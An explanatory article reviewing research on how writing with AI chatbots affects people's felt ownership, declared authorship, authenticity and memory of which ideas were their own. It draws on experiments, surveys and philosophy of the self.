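# How writing with AI affects people's sense of authorship and authentic self-expression

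## What does it mean for a text to be someone's own?

AI co-writing means writing with a language model, a program that generates prose by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. The model may complete the writer's sentences, draft from notes, rewrite a text or comment on it. People use these programs, mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT, for work emails and school essays, but also for apologies, wedding vows and diary entries, where readers expect the words to come from the person who signs them. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and communication have studied the effects on writers and readers. They use "ownership", "authorship" and "authenticity" to mean several things, so two findings that seem to conflict may concern different questions.

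An invented example shows the differences. Mara promised to come to her brother's fortieth birthday dinner but stayed late at work and did not call. The next day she types those facts into a chatbot and asks for an apology. The draft includes the sentence "I have let work come before you for years," although she had mentioned only the dinner. She reads the sentence twice, decides it is true, replaces "Dear Daniel" with his nickname, cuts a line about cherished memories and sends the message under her own name.

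Mara may or may not feel that the message is hers. Her brother will assume she wrote it, and the answer might be different again under copyright law. Someone who knows her well could also ask whether the message sounds like her, whether she means it, whether she put any effort into it, and whether she would have thought of the sentence about work by herself.

### Ownership, authorship and copyright

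Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it or is named as its author. The concept comes from organisational psychology, where researchers wanted to explain why employees treat a job, a project or a desk as theirs without legally owning it. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, a working paper from the late 1990s, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova define it as the state in which a person feels that an object, or a piece of it, is "theirs". The object can be immaterial, and they cite 1930s observations of young children who believed that a nursery rhyme belonged to them because they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission.

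Pierce and colleagues describe three routes to a feeling of ownership. The first is control. The more a person can direct and alter a thing, the more it seems part of the self. The second is intimate knowledge, for which they borrow the philosopher Simone Weil's example of a gardener who, after long enough, comes to feel that the garden belongs to him. The third is investing oneself through time, ideas, skill and energy, and they suggest that creating something is perhaps the most powerful investment of all. They offer these links as propositions for others to test, and the evidence behind them comes mostly from studies of possessions. In a later article, *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks trace the feeling to three motives: to be effective, to have an identity and to have a place to dwell.

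When a person writes alone, the three routes mostly occur together, because the only way to control the wording is to spend time producing it, and the writer gets to know it along the way. With a chatbot, a person can have one without the others. Mara has plenty of control, since she can ask for a warmer version or delete any line, but she has invested only a few minutes. She knows the missed dinner intimately but hardly knows the wording of her apology. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) applies the concept to AI writing and treats control as one path to the feeling that a text is "mine", on the grounds that people feel more ownership of outcomes they intentionally shaped. Only experiments can show whether control makes up for low investment.

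Declared authorship is whom the writer publicly names as author. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) separates it from felt ownership because the two can diverge, as when people don't feel that an AI text is theirs but still leave the AI out of the byline. Some professions have rules about who counts as an author. Medical journal editors settled on criteria partly in response to ghostwriting. As Draxler and colleagues summarise them, an author contributes significantly to the conception or the data analysis, drafts or critically revises the text, approves the final version and takes responsibility for the work. Mara conceived her apology, approved it and will answer for it to her family, but it is doubtful whether a nickname and one deleted line amount to critical revision. The chatbot did the drafting but can't take responsibility for the text. The journal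 *Nature* and other scientific outlets discourage or prohibit naming such tools as authors.

Legal authorship concerns who holds the rights to a text. In 2023, Draxler and colleagues found that legislation varied widely across countries, and that people still debated whether a model's developers, or those whose work was used to train it, had a claim on its output. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, assigned the rights to its customers in its terms at that time, but required them to state that the content was AI-generated. Legal rights don't determine whether writers feel a text is their own, since they can sell all the rights to a book and still think of it as theirs.

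### Four senses of authenticity

An authentic voice is expression that fits the person who signs it, and there are at least four ways for a text to fit.

Habitual style is the most measurable sense in which a text can be someone's own. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses the linguists David Crystal and Derek Davy's definition of style as a selection of language habits, the "idiosyncrasies which characterize an individual's uniqueness". Style in this sense excludes whatever any apology would contain. The words "I am sorry" therefore don't count as Mara's style, but her habit of joking when she is embarrassed does, and the chatbot's draft had no jokes. The study asked people to edit AI drafts of apologies, vows and similar texts to reflect their own style, using invented details to protect privacy. Since nobody needed to be sorry for anything, the results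 bear on style and not on sincerity.

A text may also be someone's own because they endorse it. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what makes a desire a person's own, since people have many desires they never chose. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. The craving moves the addict to act, but the addict does not want it to, and Frankfurt considers it to that extent an alien force. A desire becomes fully a person's own when they identify with it, meaning that they want to be moved by it, wherever it came from. Frankfurt was not discussing texts, but if his idea applies to them, Mara's endorsement can make a chatbot's sentence her own, and without it even a sentence she typed herself in anger can fail to be hers.

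The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that the desire to have a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should settle what is really the person's own. The objection has some force when someone approves a fluent draft. Mara approved the line about work almost as soon as she had read it, perhaps partly because it was well phrased.

The critic Lionel Trilling, in *Sincerity and Authenticity* (1972), described sincerity as a match between what a person avows and what the person actually feels. By that standard, Mara's apology is sincere if she is sorry, whether or not she used a chatbot. But her brother cannot observe her feelings. He has to rely on signs, and the trouble she took is one of the better ones, because a person who did not care would be unlikely to take it. Effort is therefore evidence of sincerity, though not part of Trilling's definition, and people do treat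 it as important. In online discussions of AI-assisted wedding vows that Baumler and colleagues describe, some participants called the practice "icky" or took it as a sign of too little care or effort. Others saw no difference between personalising an AI draft and adapting sample vows.

In the last sense, a text is someone's own because they found out what they thought by writing it. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people often start with only a confused sense of what they feel or want, and that finding words for it, which he called articulation, changes the feeling itself. Someone who writes an apology unaided has to choose between "I forgot", "I was busy" and "I didn't want to come", and may learn something from the choice. Mara skipped that search, though she did learn something from a sentence she had not written. One could say that she missed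 the work that would have made the insight hers, or that she learned from the sentence as people have always learned from poems and the remarks of friends. The second reading finds some support in Taylor's *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), where he held that people work out who they are in dialogue with others. It remains an open question whether exchanges with a language model count as that kind of dialogue.

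A text can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Mara had personalised the chatbot in a simple way, by giving it a few hundred of her old messages, and had sent the result unread. It might have had her lower-case letters and her jokes, but she would have endorsed none of it. If she had written every word alone but felt no regret and only wanted peace before Christmas, the style would have been hers but the apology insincere. If she had spent an hour rejecting the chatbot's drafts because each one got the offence slightly wrong, the final text could still have sounded nothing like her, but she would have put effort into it and known much better what she was sorry for. The message she did send does well on endorsement and badly on style and effort. Her brother sees only the finished message, so he can directly check only its style.

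### Ghostwriters and greeting cards

Long before chatbots existed, people signed texts they had not written. Ghostwriting means publishing a text without crediting the person who wrote it. According to Draxler and colleagues, the usual reasons are lack of time or rhetorical skill, the sales appeal of a public figure's name, money, and pressure to build a reputation. How much people mind depends on what readers assume. Few people expect politicians to draft their speeches alone, and a politician who delivers a speech publicly endorses it and takes responsibility for it. People mind more when a medical paper is ghostwritten, because readers rely on the named authors having done the work.

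A greeting card is an even purer case of borrowed words. The buyer signs a stranger's verse but deceives nobody, because the printing shows that the buyer didn't write it. The card shows that the buyer remembered the occasion, chose this card and posted it. Any words in the buyer's own style are in the handwritten line underneath. Mara's apology is about as ready-made as the verse, but it looks as if she wrote it herself, like the handwritten line.

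A human ghostwriter charges a fee and normally has to spend time with the client, so hardly anyone hires one to write an apology for a missed dinner. Chatbots cost little or nothing and answer in seconds, and they have brought ghostwriting to private messages, where readers have no settled expectation that someone else may have helped.

### Forms of AI help

How much of a text remains the writer's depends partly on which writing tasks the AI does. Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 model of writing is a common way to describe those tasks. As Baumler and colleagues summarise it, writers plan what to express, put the plans into words ("translating") and review the result, while monitoring when to switch between these processes. The order is not fixed, so a writer who finds halfway through a sentence that the plan was wrong may return to planning.

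Autocomplete suggestions are continuations that the model offers while a person types, which they can accept or ignore. In Zhang and colleagues' editor, the writer clicks a button, a single sentence appears in grey at the cursor, and the Tab key turns it into ordinary black text. A suggestion can supply an idea as well as help with translating ideas into words. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier research in which writers saw suggested phrases more as ideas and suggested single words more as predictions.

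When a model drafts from a writer's notes, the writer plans, the model translates the plan into text, and the writer reviews the result. Baumler and colleagues had participants supply at least 30 characters of detail, such as where a couple met. OpenAI's o4-mini turned the details into a draft of about 150 words, and participants then spent at least two minutes post-editing (revising the model's draft).

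When rewriting, the model corrects the user's own text, shortens it or changes its tone. A request to make a paragraph "more professional" can replace every phrase in it. When giving feedback, the model comments on the text, and the writer decides what to change and how to word it. Product labels don't reliably show which kind of help a tool gives. For example, one mode of the editor by Zhang and colleagues features "Emma", a style-and-tone coach, but Emma mostly supplies short sentences to insert, through the same mechanism as the plain suggestion button.

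Habitual style and discovery both depend heavily on translating, or turning ideas into sentences, so having AI draft from notes puts both at risk. Endorsement is closer to reviewing, and a writer who reads the draft carefully can still give or withhold it. Writers' own preferences roughly follow this division. According to Baumler and colleagues, a 2025 study by Reza and others found that where personal voice matters, writers accept AI help with planning but resist it for translating and reviewing. Where content is the main contribution, they prefer to do the planning themselves and are more willing to let AI handle the phrasing.

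### How many people write with AI

The best evidence on what people ask AI for comes from ChatGPT's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Writing was one of three topics that together made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to a passage from the findings in National Review, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and in about two-thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they supplied, for instance by editing, critiquing or translating it, rather than write something new.

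Harvard's D3, a research institute, concluded that for the average professional ChatGPT is "less of a ghostwriter" and more of an editor. That fairly describes the requests, but the figure measures what users give ChatGPT, not how much of it remains in the output. A translation keeps none of the original words, and an edit can change most of them.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, and that writing was still among the top three uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, shows that writing comes up more often at work than outside it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that creating written and visual materials was still the leading work-related use in the first quarter, though it was declining as more specialised tasks grew. All these 2026 figures exclude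 accounts provided by employers, so they understate writing at work.

Surveys give a more modest picture, because many people who use chatbots do not write with them. About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Yet in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American adult citizens in April, 54% said that they never use AI tools to help them write, and only 16% did so daily or weekly. In August 2025 YouGov had put the share who never do at 60%. In both surveys YouGov asked those who do write with AI how they had used it:

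| Use, among people who write with AI | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 50% | 51% |
| Doing research | 47% | 51% |
| Rewording sentences or phrases | 48% | 45% |
| Writing parts of a text | 35% | 38% |
| Revising a whole text | 33% | 32% |
| Writing a whole text, then editing it | 18% | 22% |
| Writing a whole text, sent unedited | 8% | 14% |

Most of these changes are too small to mean much. The rise in unedited texts is the largest, but less than half of each sample answered, so some of it may be noise. If the figure is accurate, 14% of AI-using writers is roughly 6% of all American adults.

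People are more reluctant to use AI for messages to a particular person. In the April survey, 39% told YouGov they would not consider having AI draft or proofread written content, and 52% would not consider having it write an email to someone. One in five respondents had already used AI to write such an email. In a separate YouGov survey, 11% of Americans, and 21% of those under 30, said they had submitted AI-produced work as their own.

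## Do people feel that text written with AI belongs to them?

The people who told YouGov that they had submitted AI-produced work as their own were declaring authorship, but they may or may not have felt that the work was theirs. Draxler and colleagues measured both declared authorship and feelings of ownership in the same people, in two experiments in July and December 2022 with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In the first experiment, participants mostly judged that AI-generated postcards belonged to the AI, yet most of them signed the postcards with their own names and did not mention the AI. Draxler and colleagues called this the AI Ghostwriter Effect.

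### Signing postcards from New York

In the first experiment, 30 native English speakers each produced four postcards to a friend, as if visiting New York. They wrote one without help. For another, they received a finished GPT-3 text and could change up to 30 words. They chose one from three AI texts and were given one with no choice, and they could not edit either of these. The researchers had generated the AI texts in advance, so participants could not tell the model what to write. Participants then uploaded all four postcards to a blog-style website, where they could type anything into an empty author field.

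Draxler and colleagues measured ownership by asking "To whom should this text belong?", with answers on a slider from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). Ratings for all three kinds of AI postcard leaned towards the AI and differed clearly from ratings for the self-written one, but not reliably from each other. Editing moved the average slightly towards "me", but a sample of 30 is too small to show whether that shift was real.

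In each of the three AI conditions, only six or seven of the 30 participants credited the AI. Those who did named it alone more often when they had contributed less to the text. When they had edited the postcard, they always listed a person as well. Three of the six who credited the AI for a postcard they had chosen named it alone, as did six of the seven who credited it for a postcard they had received.

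The experiment also tested whether personalising the AI's text affected ownership. All participants answered 18 writing prompts and supplied five older texts, such as blog posts or emails to friends. For half of them, the researchers used this material to fine-tune GPT-3, which means training it further so that its output resembles the samples. The other half received standard texts but were told that these were personalised too. The fine-tuned model's postcards were somewhat closer to the participants' own writing, with a similarity score of 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the standard ones, but personalisation had no detectable effect on ownership.

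Draxler and colleagues conclude that the AI Ghostwriter Effect does not depend on the quality of personalisation, but their evidence is thin. Each group had 15 people, and the fine-tuning used fewer examples than OpenAI recommended. In their statistical comparison, "no difference" came out only about 2.4 times as likely as "some difference", which statisticians usually regard as weak support.

In the second experiment, 96 new participants each received two finished postcards, both written by GPT-3. The researchers attributed one to an AI and the other to an invented human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time participants picked the author from a list that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name. They claimed slightly more ownership when they believed that an AI had written the text. They also credited the AI a little less often than the human, with 71 naming the AI and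 79 naming Sasha or another human author. The paper reports this gap of eight people as highly significant, but it gives a McNemar's test statistic of 31.9, when these counts allow at most 8. The evidence that people treat human ghostwriters more fairly is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

The change between the two experiments was much larger than the gap between Sasha and the AI. About one in five participants credited the AI when they were given an empty field, and about three in four did when its name was on a list. The experiments differed in other ways too, but with an empty field, people have to think of crediting a program and decide what to call it. Many of those who left the AI out in the first experiment may not have been hiding anything. Even with the list, how people signed a text was a poor guide to whether they felt it was theirs, with a correlation of only 0.24 between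 felt ownership and crediting the AI (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

### Longer prompts and shorter suggestions

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested whether people feel that AI-written text is more their own when they write a longer prompt. They asked 31 people to produce four short stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns such as "house, grandpa and mug". Participants wrote one story alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the other three, one from a participant's prompt of three words, one from a prompt of 50 to 100 words and one from a prompt of 150 to 200 words. Participants could submit each prompt only once and could not edit the result.

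Participants then rated their personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into one ownership score. The researchers also asked how mentally demanding the task was and how hard people had worked, and computed how similar in meaning each prompt was to the finished story.

| How the story came about | Ownership (1–7) | Mental demand (1–7) | Effort (1–7) | Similarity of prompt and story (0–1) |
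|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.27 |
| 50–100-word prompt | 3.90 | 2.68 | 3.39 | 0.43 |
| 150–200-word prompt | 4.57 | 3.90 | 3.94 | 0.59 |
| Written alone | 6.29 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came as prompts grew from three words to about 67, the average length in the middle condition. With three words, people could do little more than pass on the nouns. In longer prompts they began to tell the story themselves, and two in five of these prompts contained only plot and read like unfinished stories. One participant said that with longer prompts "I could influence what was on display".

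In a second experiment with 34 new people, Joshi and Vogel tested when longer prompts stop increasing people's sense of ownership. They required prompts of at least 150, 175 or 200 words. Although the longest prompts could exceed the length of the story, ownership ratings stayed between 4.5 and 4.7 in all three conditions, compared with 6.2 for stories people wrote alone.

With autocomplete, people receive suggestions as they write instead of describing the text they want in a prompt. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) asked 131 people to write three argumentative essays of at least 250 words each: one alone, one with sentence suggestions from GPT-3 and one with paragraph suggestions. People could press Tab to see up to five suggestions and accept, change or dismiss them. Between January and August 2023, the researchers recruited participants, including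 administrative staff and patients, through the health system of a large American university and watched them write over Zoom to make sure nobody used other tools.

On a 20-point scale, ownership averaged about 19.4 for essays written alone, 15.7 with sentence suggestions and 13.7 with paragraph suggestions. Although writers felt the least ownership of essays with paragraph suggestions, two independent raters scored these slightly higher than unaided essays (by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale). Sentence suggestions lowered quality by 0.29 points, perhaps because they kept interrupting the writer's train of thought. Writers did not become more satisfied when quality improved. Joshi and Vogel describe a similar result from an older tool that suggested metaphors to poets, who felt less ownership, especially when the suggestions were good.

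These results suggest that the more of a text the AI writes, the less it feels like the writer's own. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites a study that found a direct correlation between ownership and the share of the text that the user had written. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that ownership also depends on how people see the AI as a partner and how they judge its contribution. In one study it summarises, academic writers cared most about owning the ideas and content, while creative writers cared about the form and the language. An AI that rewrites every sentence but keeps the argument would therefore reduce a poet's sense of ownership much more than a typical academic's.

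### Results with newer models

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old, and a better model might increase writers' sense of ownership by following their prompts more closely and returning more of their own ideas. In 2024, Joshi and Vogel gave their participants' prompts to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the resulting stories were no closer to the prompts than the original stories were.

Later experiments also find that people feel less ownership of work produced with AI. Zhang and colleagues found that ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a 7-point scale when people wrote with sentence suggestions in the team's 2026 editor. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports reduced ownership among programming students, so the effect extends beyond prose. It also summarises a study by Wasi and others in which people felt less ownership of AI-generated poems than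 of AI-generated emails, and were willing to claim authorship of texts they did not feel they owned. The AI Ghostwriter Effect therefore seems to apply to more than postcards.

In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), Joshi and Vogel again studied short stories, this time written with GPT-4.5, and made short prompts laborious to send. One version of the interface required people to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds, and another required them to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Each extra word reduced the time or the number of movements required, and a 150-word prompt removed the requirement. The median prompt grew from 15 words with an ordinary button to 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Median ownership, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 28 with the ordinary button to 41 with the delay and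 47.5 with the slider, still just below the middle of the scale. The 29 participants always used the ordinary button first, so practice may account for some of the rise.

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people from the United States and Britain. Creators felt less authentic about AI-assisted creative work than about work they had made without AI. They also felt less connected to it as an expression of who they are, and reported more guilt, shame and disgust. The experiments concern creative work in general, so the findings may not apply to routine emails. Carson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by He in which experts lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices. They suggest that AI displaces the skills and judgements that experts have built their identities on.

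### Evidence that ownership stays high

People can feel less ownership of text written with AI and still feel a good deal of it. In the study by Dhillon and colleagues, ownership ratings averaged almost 16 out of 20 for essays written with sentence suggestions, and stayed above the midpoint even with paragraph suggestions. The very low scores come from tasks in which people contributed almost nothing, such as a three-word prompt.

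People may feel more ownership of a text when AI only comments on their draft, because they still do the writing. *AnchoredAI* (2025) found that attaching AI comments to the relevant passages increased writers' feelings of agency and ownership. The study compared two ways of giving AI feedback, so it does not show whether writers who receive AI comments feel as much ownership as they would without AI.

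Raichura, Hadjikhani and Elkin, in *PRISM*, surveyed 246 pupils at a public high school in California and found that those who used AI more often to brainstorm, draft, edit and get unstuck felt more strongly that their AI-assisted schoolwork was still their own. This finding fits least well with the experiments. The correlation between AI use and sense of authorship was 0.45, and it barely changed when the researchers controlled for grade, gender, writing ability, workload and school policy. Heavier users also considered themselves less creative in their school writing.

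This does not show that using more AI makes pupils feel more like authors, because Raichura and colleagues compare different people at one moment, while the experiments compare the same person with and without AI. Raichura and colleagues offer three possible explanations: pupils who feel less creative may turn to AI more often, frequent users may see it as a tool that they direct, or they may persuade themselves that the work is theirs in order to feel better about using it. Pupils may also avoid AI because they think that work done with it is not really their own. One group in the survey fits this last explanation. Its 76 pupils hardly ever used AI and rated their authorship of AI-assisted work at 1.8 out of 5, while the group that used AI most rated theirs at 3.4.

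Pupils may also have understood "AI-assisted work" differently, since someone who asks for a spelling check and someone who asks for three paragraphs can both say that they often use AI. Authorship averaged 2.85 across the whole sample, slightly below the midpoint, so pupils as a group were ambivalent. The survey does show that experiments that require volunteers to use AI may miss an important difference between people, because those who choose to use it could be the ones it bothers least.

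### Does ownership follow effort or control?

Pierce and colleagues counted both control and the investment of oneself among the routes to a sense of ownership. If that sense depends on effort, any tool that saves work will weaken it, but if it depends on control, a tool could save a lot of work without weakening it much, provided that the writer makes the important decisions.

Several findings suggest that people feel more ownership of a text when they put more effort into it. In Joshi and Vogel's first prompt-length experiment, ownership correlated strongly with reported effort (0.66) and mental demand (0.65), and less with time spent (0.45). In their 2026 experiments, mental demand predicted ownership better than any other measure, including prompt length. One participant who had to move the slider reported a slightly deeper connection to the story "since I sort of had to work for it",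 although moving the slider did not affect the plot.

But effort cannot fully explain the differences in ownership. People who wrote a prompt of 150 to 200 words rated their ownership 1.7 points lower than people who wrote the story themselves, yet the two groups reported about as much effort and mental demand. The small differences in effort and mental demand in the table above were not statistically significant. The prompt writers had done nearly all the work of writing a story, and then the model replaced their sentences with its own. Dhillon and colleagues also found that ownership fell sharply with AI suggestions while reported workload did not change. But their workload score averaged effort with time pressure, frustration and other factors, so less effort could have been offset by more frustration.

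Carson and colleagues tested effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get, and ruled it out as an explanation for their results. The creators' impression that AI-assisted work contained less of their love best accounted for its lower authenticity, even after the analysis took perceived effort into account. This is a statistical association between two feelings, and people who already feel that a work is not authentically theirs may say that it contains less love for that reason.

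The clearest evidence that control increases people's sense of ownership comes from a 2022 study by Lehmann and others, summarised by Joshi and Vogel. People felt more ownership when they had to accept each AI suggestion themselves than when the program inserted suggestions automatically. Accepting a suggestion takes almost no work, so the difference is hard to attribute to effort. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with AI suggestions. Participants first watched a video on how to use the tool, which for some also explained how it worked. From what participants did and said, the researchers concluded that feelings of control and ownership depended mainly on what the interface allowed people to do, and less on whether they understood the system.

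People can feel in control without exercising that control well. Rismani and colleagues planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. The people who had learned how the system worked found it easier to use, but they accepted more of the faulty suggestions and handed in letters with more errors.

In the postcard experiment by Draxler and colleagues, people felt more control when they could edit a text than when they could only choose or receive one, but they did not reliably feel more ownership. Feeling more control did predict feeling more ownership, but only modestly. A control rating 10 points closer to "me" went with an ownership rating about 2 points closer to "me". Changing thirty words may be too little to make a text feel like one's own. Draxler and colleagues mention earlier research in which many people who remixed other people's videos felt they had to make substantial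 changes before they could see the result as their own.

Effort and control are hard to separate because the most useful kind of effort also gives control. A person who thinks about how a story should end works harder and also decides how it ends. In the second of Joshi and Vogel's 2026 experiments, which had 30 participants, ownership correlated strongly with mental demand (0.62) and only weakly with physical demand (0.35), so tedious movement alone seems to matter little. That experiment also added AI-generated hints, such as a question about how the characters' relationship influences the story. With the delay or the slider in place, the hints lengthened prompts by more than 100 words and brought the stories closer to the prompts, but they did not raise ownership, perhaps because the model had suggested what to think about.

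The most plausible reading is that people feel ownership when they make decisions that show in the text, and that effort counts mainly when it goes into those decisions. This would explain why a long prompt narrows the gap without closing it, since it lets people decide the plot but leaves the wording to the model. A direct test would have to give some people tedious work that doesn't change the text and others easy choices that change it a lot. The slider comes close to the tedious work, but the people who used it also wrote longer prompts.

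### What the ratings can and cannot show

Many of these conclusions rest on a single question, "To whom should this text belong?", which is as much about entitlement as about feeling. Someone could answer "me" because they were paid to do the task or because software can't own things. On the slider used by Draxler and colleagues, giving the AI a larger share of ownership also reduces the writer's share. A person who feels that a postcard belongs to nobody can only leave the slider in the middle, which would look like equal sharing.

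Dhillon and colleagues introduced their question by telling people that they had collaborated with an AI. This wording encourages people to give the AI some of the credit, and it makes no sense for an essay they wrote alone. Some of the drop from 19.4 may therefore come from how the question was worded.

The four questions that Joshi and Vogel used are better because one oddly worded question affects the result less, and the answers agreed closely with each other. Averaging the answers can still hide differences that matter outside the laboratory. Mara, for example, might take full responsibility for her apology but feel little emotional connection to its sentences.

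Another drawback of assigned tasks is that participants write about things they had no prior wish to write about, such as a house, a grandpa and a mug. People who start with something to say may feel that it is theirs however it was worded, or they may mind much more when a model changes it. Most of the experiments also had participants write both alone and with AI, often within an hour or two. This removes differences between people, but it also makes the contrast obvious, and participants can guess that the researchers expect a difference. In daily life, few people write the same kind of message both ways and compare.

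Finally, almost none of these texts were sent to anyone. The postcards described an imaginary trip and appeared on a website instead of going to a friend. Draxler and colleagues expect that this made people more willing to credit the AI, because they had less to lose. If so, people hide the AI's role more often in real correspondence than they did in the study. The effect on people's sense of ownership is harder to predict. A friend's reply might make the sender feel more responsible for a message, or embarrassed about having contributed so little to it. These studies measured ownership in brief sessions, so they can't show whether the feeling grows or fades in the month after a text is shared.

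### Why people sign anyway

Draxler and colleagues asked participants whether people should have to mark AI-assisted texts. In the first experiment, 17 of 30 said no, and some of them saw the AI as an instrument, with one calling it "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". In the second experiment, a participant compared it to Word and Google Docs, which nobody lists as co-authors. On this view, the signature shows whose message it is, and it hardly matters who chose the words.

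Others thought that approval was enough. One participant was satisfied as long as the sender reviewed the text before sending it. Another, from the group whose postcards were not personalised, saw no need for a label if the text "reflects who you are" and the sender had picked the message that suited them best. These arguments resemble Frankfurt's idea of endorsement. They also explain how someone can sign a text in good faith while moving the ownership slider towards the AI, because the signature expresses approval of the text while the slider records where it came from.

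Some participants worried about how the reader would react. One wrote, "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered," and another expected the recipient to conclude that little thought had gone into the postcard. A participant might sign only their own name to hide the AI's part and avoid this reaction, or because they believe the AI had no part worth mentioning, and the signature alone doesn't show which.

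A few participants pointed to custom. One noted that a whole industry of people had produced text for others to publish long before language models. Yet when the ghostwriter was supposedly a human called Sasha, participants gave reasons for crediting Sasha that would be hard to apply to software. They said that the text was Sasha's intellectual property, that they would want credit if they were Sasha, and that "we don't want to hurt their feelings".

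In the first experiment, 13 of 30 participants wanted AI use declared, as did 59 of 96 in the second. They mostly cited ethics and transparency, and one said that leaving it out "feels a bit like cheating". In the second experiment, more people credited the AI (71) than thought that doing so should be compulsory.

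## Can writers remember which words and ideas were theirs?

A writer who wants to credit the AI has to remember what it contributed. Psychologists call the ability to recall where, when and how one got a piece of information source memory. Item memory is only knowing that one has encountered the information before. For example, someone can recognise a joke without remembering who told it.

### Unconscious borrowing

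The leading account, the source monitoring framework, holds that people work out where a memory came from by examining what else they remember, such as how a page looked, where they were, or the effort of thinking something through. When they recall few such details, they rely on how familiar or fluent the idea seems. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) point out that co-writing weakens these clues because the model's fluent sentences end up in the same document as the writer's own.

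Long before chatbots, psychologists studied unconscious plagiarism, in which a person remembers someone else's idea but takes it for a new one or for their own. In the classic experiment, people come up with ideas in a group, then later try to recall only their own ideas and to think of new ones. In both tasks, they produce some ideas that came from other members of the group. Stark and Perfect (2006), in *Elaboration inflation*, adapted this experiment to study how working on an idea affects later claims to it. Research of this kind found that people were no more likely to claim another person's idea after imagining it, but much more likely to claim it after improving it. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a 2007 experiment by Stark and others in which the effect of improvement persisted even though participants had to consider explicitly where each idea came from.

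Post-editing often involves improving someone else's idea, so these results suggest that people who rework a model's suggestions will later tend to claim them as their own.

### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. In the first session, each participant received eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and came up with five ideas for each problem, noting each idea in one to three keywords. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone worked in all four combinations: AI for neither step, for both, for the idea only, and for the sentence only. When using the chatbot, participants could paste text into the answer field and delete it, but they couldn't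 type there.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. The keywords did not reappear. For each sentence they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. These are the estimates from the researchers' statistical models:

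| Idea | Sentence | Correct about idea | Confidence about idea | Correct about sentence | Confidence about sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 85 | 91.5% | 86 |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 80 | 79.0% | 83 |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80 | 80.0% | 83 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 79 | 89.2% | 83 |

When participants took an idea from the chatbot but wrote the sentence themselves (second row), they later claimed the idea as their own about six times in ten. This is less accurate than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

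Participants' confidence fell by only about five points where their accuracy fell by more than fifty, and for these ideas their confidence was no useful guide to whether an answer was right. At the end, they also overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

People were much better at recognising sentences they had worked on than at remembering whether the words and ideas came from them or the AI, although using AI lowered recognition too. They recognised about 98% of the sentences they had produced entirely alone and 88% of those they had produced entirely with AI. They also claimed to remember working on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen.

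### Why people remembered mixed work worst

Writing a sentence about the chatbot's idea resembles improving another person's idea, because the writer has to think about how it would work. A week later, the writer may mistake the memory of that thinking for a memory of having had the idea. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that ideas are especially easy to misattribute because they leave few visual details to remember. Using an analysis that separates recollection from guessing, they estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When people had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences.

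The design of the test probably also contributed. Participants saw only the sentence, so anyone who remembered writing it could easily assume that the idea was also theirs. This assumption is right when the idea and sentence have the same source and wrong when they don't, which would explain how accuracy could fall below chance. It would also mean that people did well on consistent work partly because this assumption happened to be right, not because they remembered better. Over half of the participants said that writing style, such as tone or American spelling, could help them decide. Zindulka and colleagues argue that style alone cannot explain the results, because people who try to spot AI text by its style usually do little better than chance.

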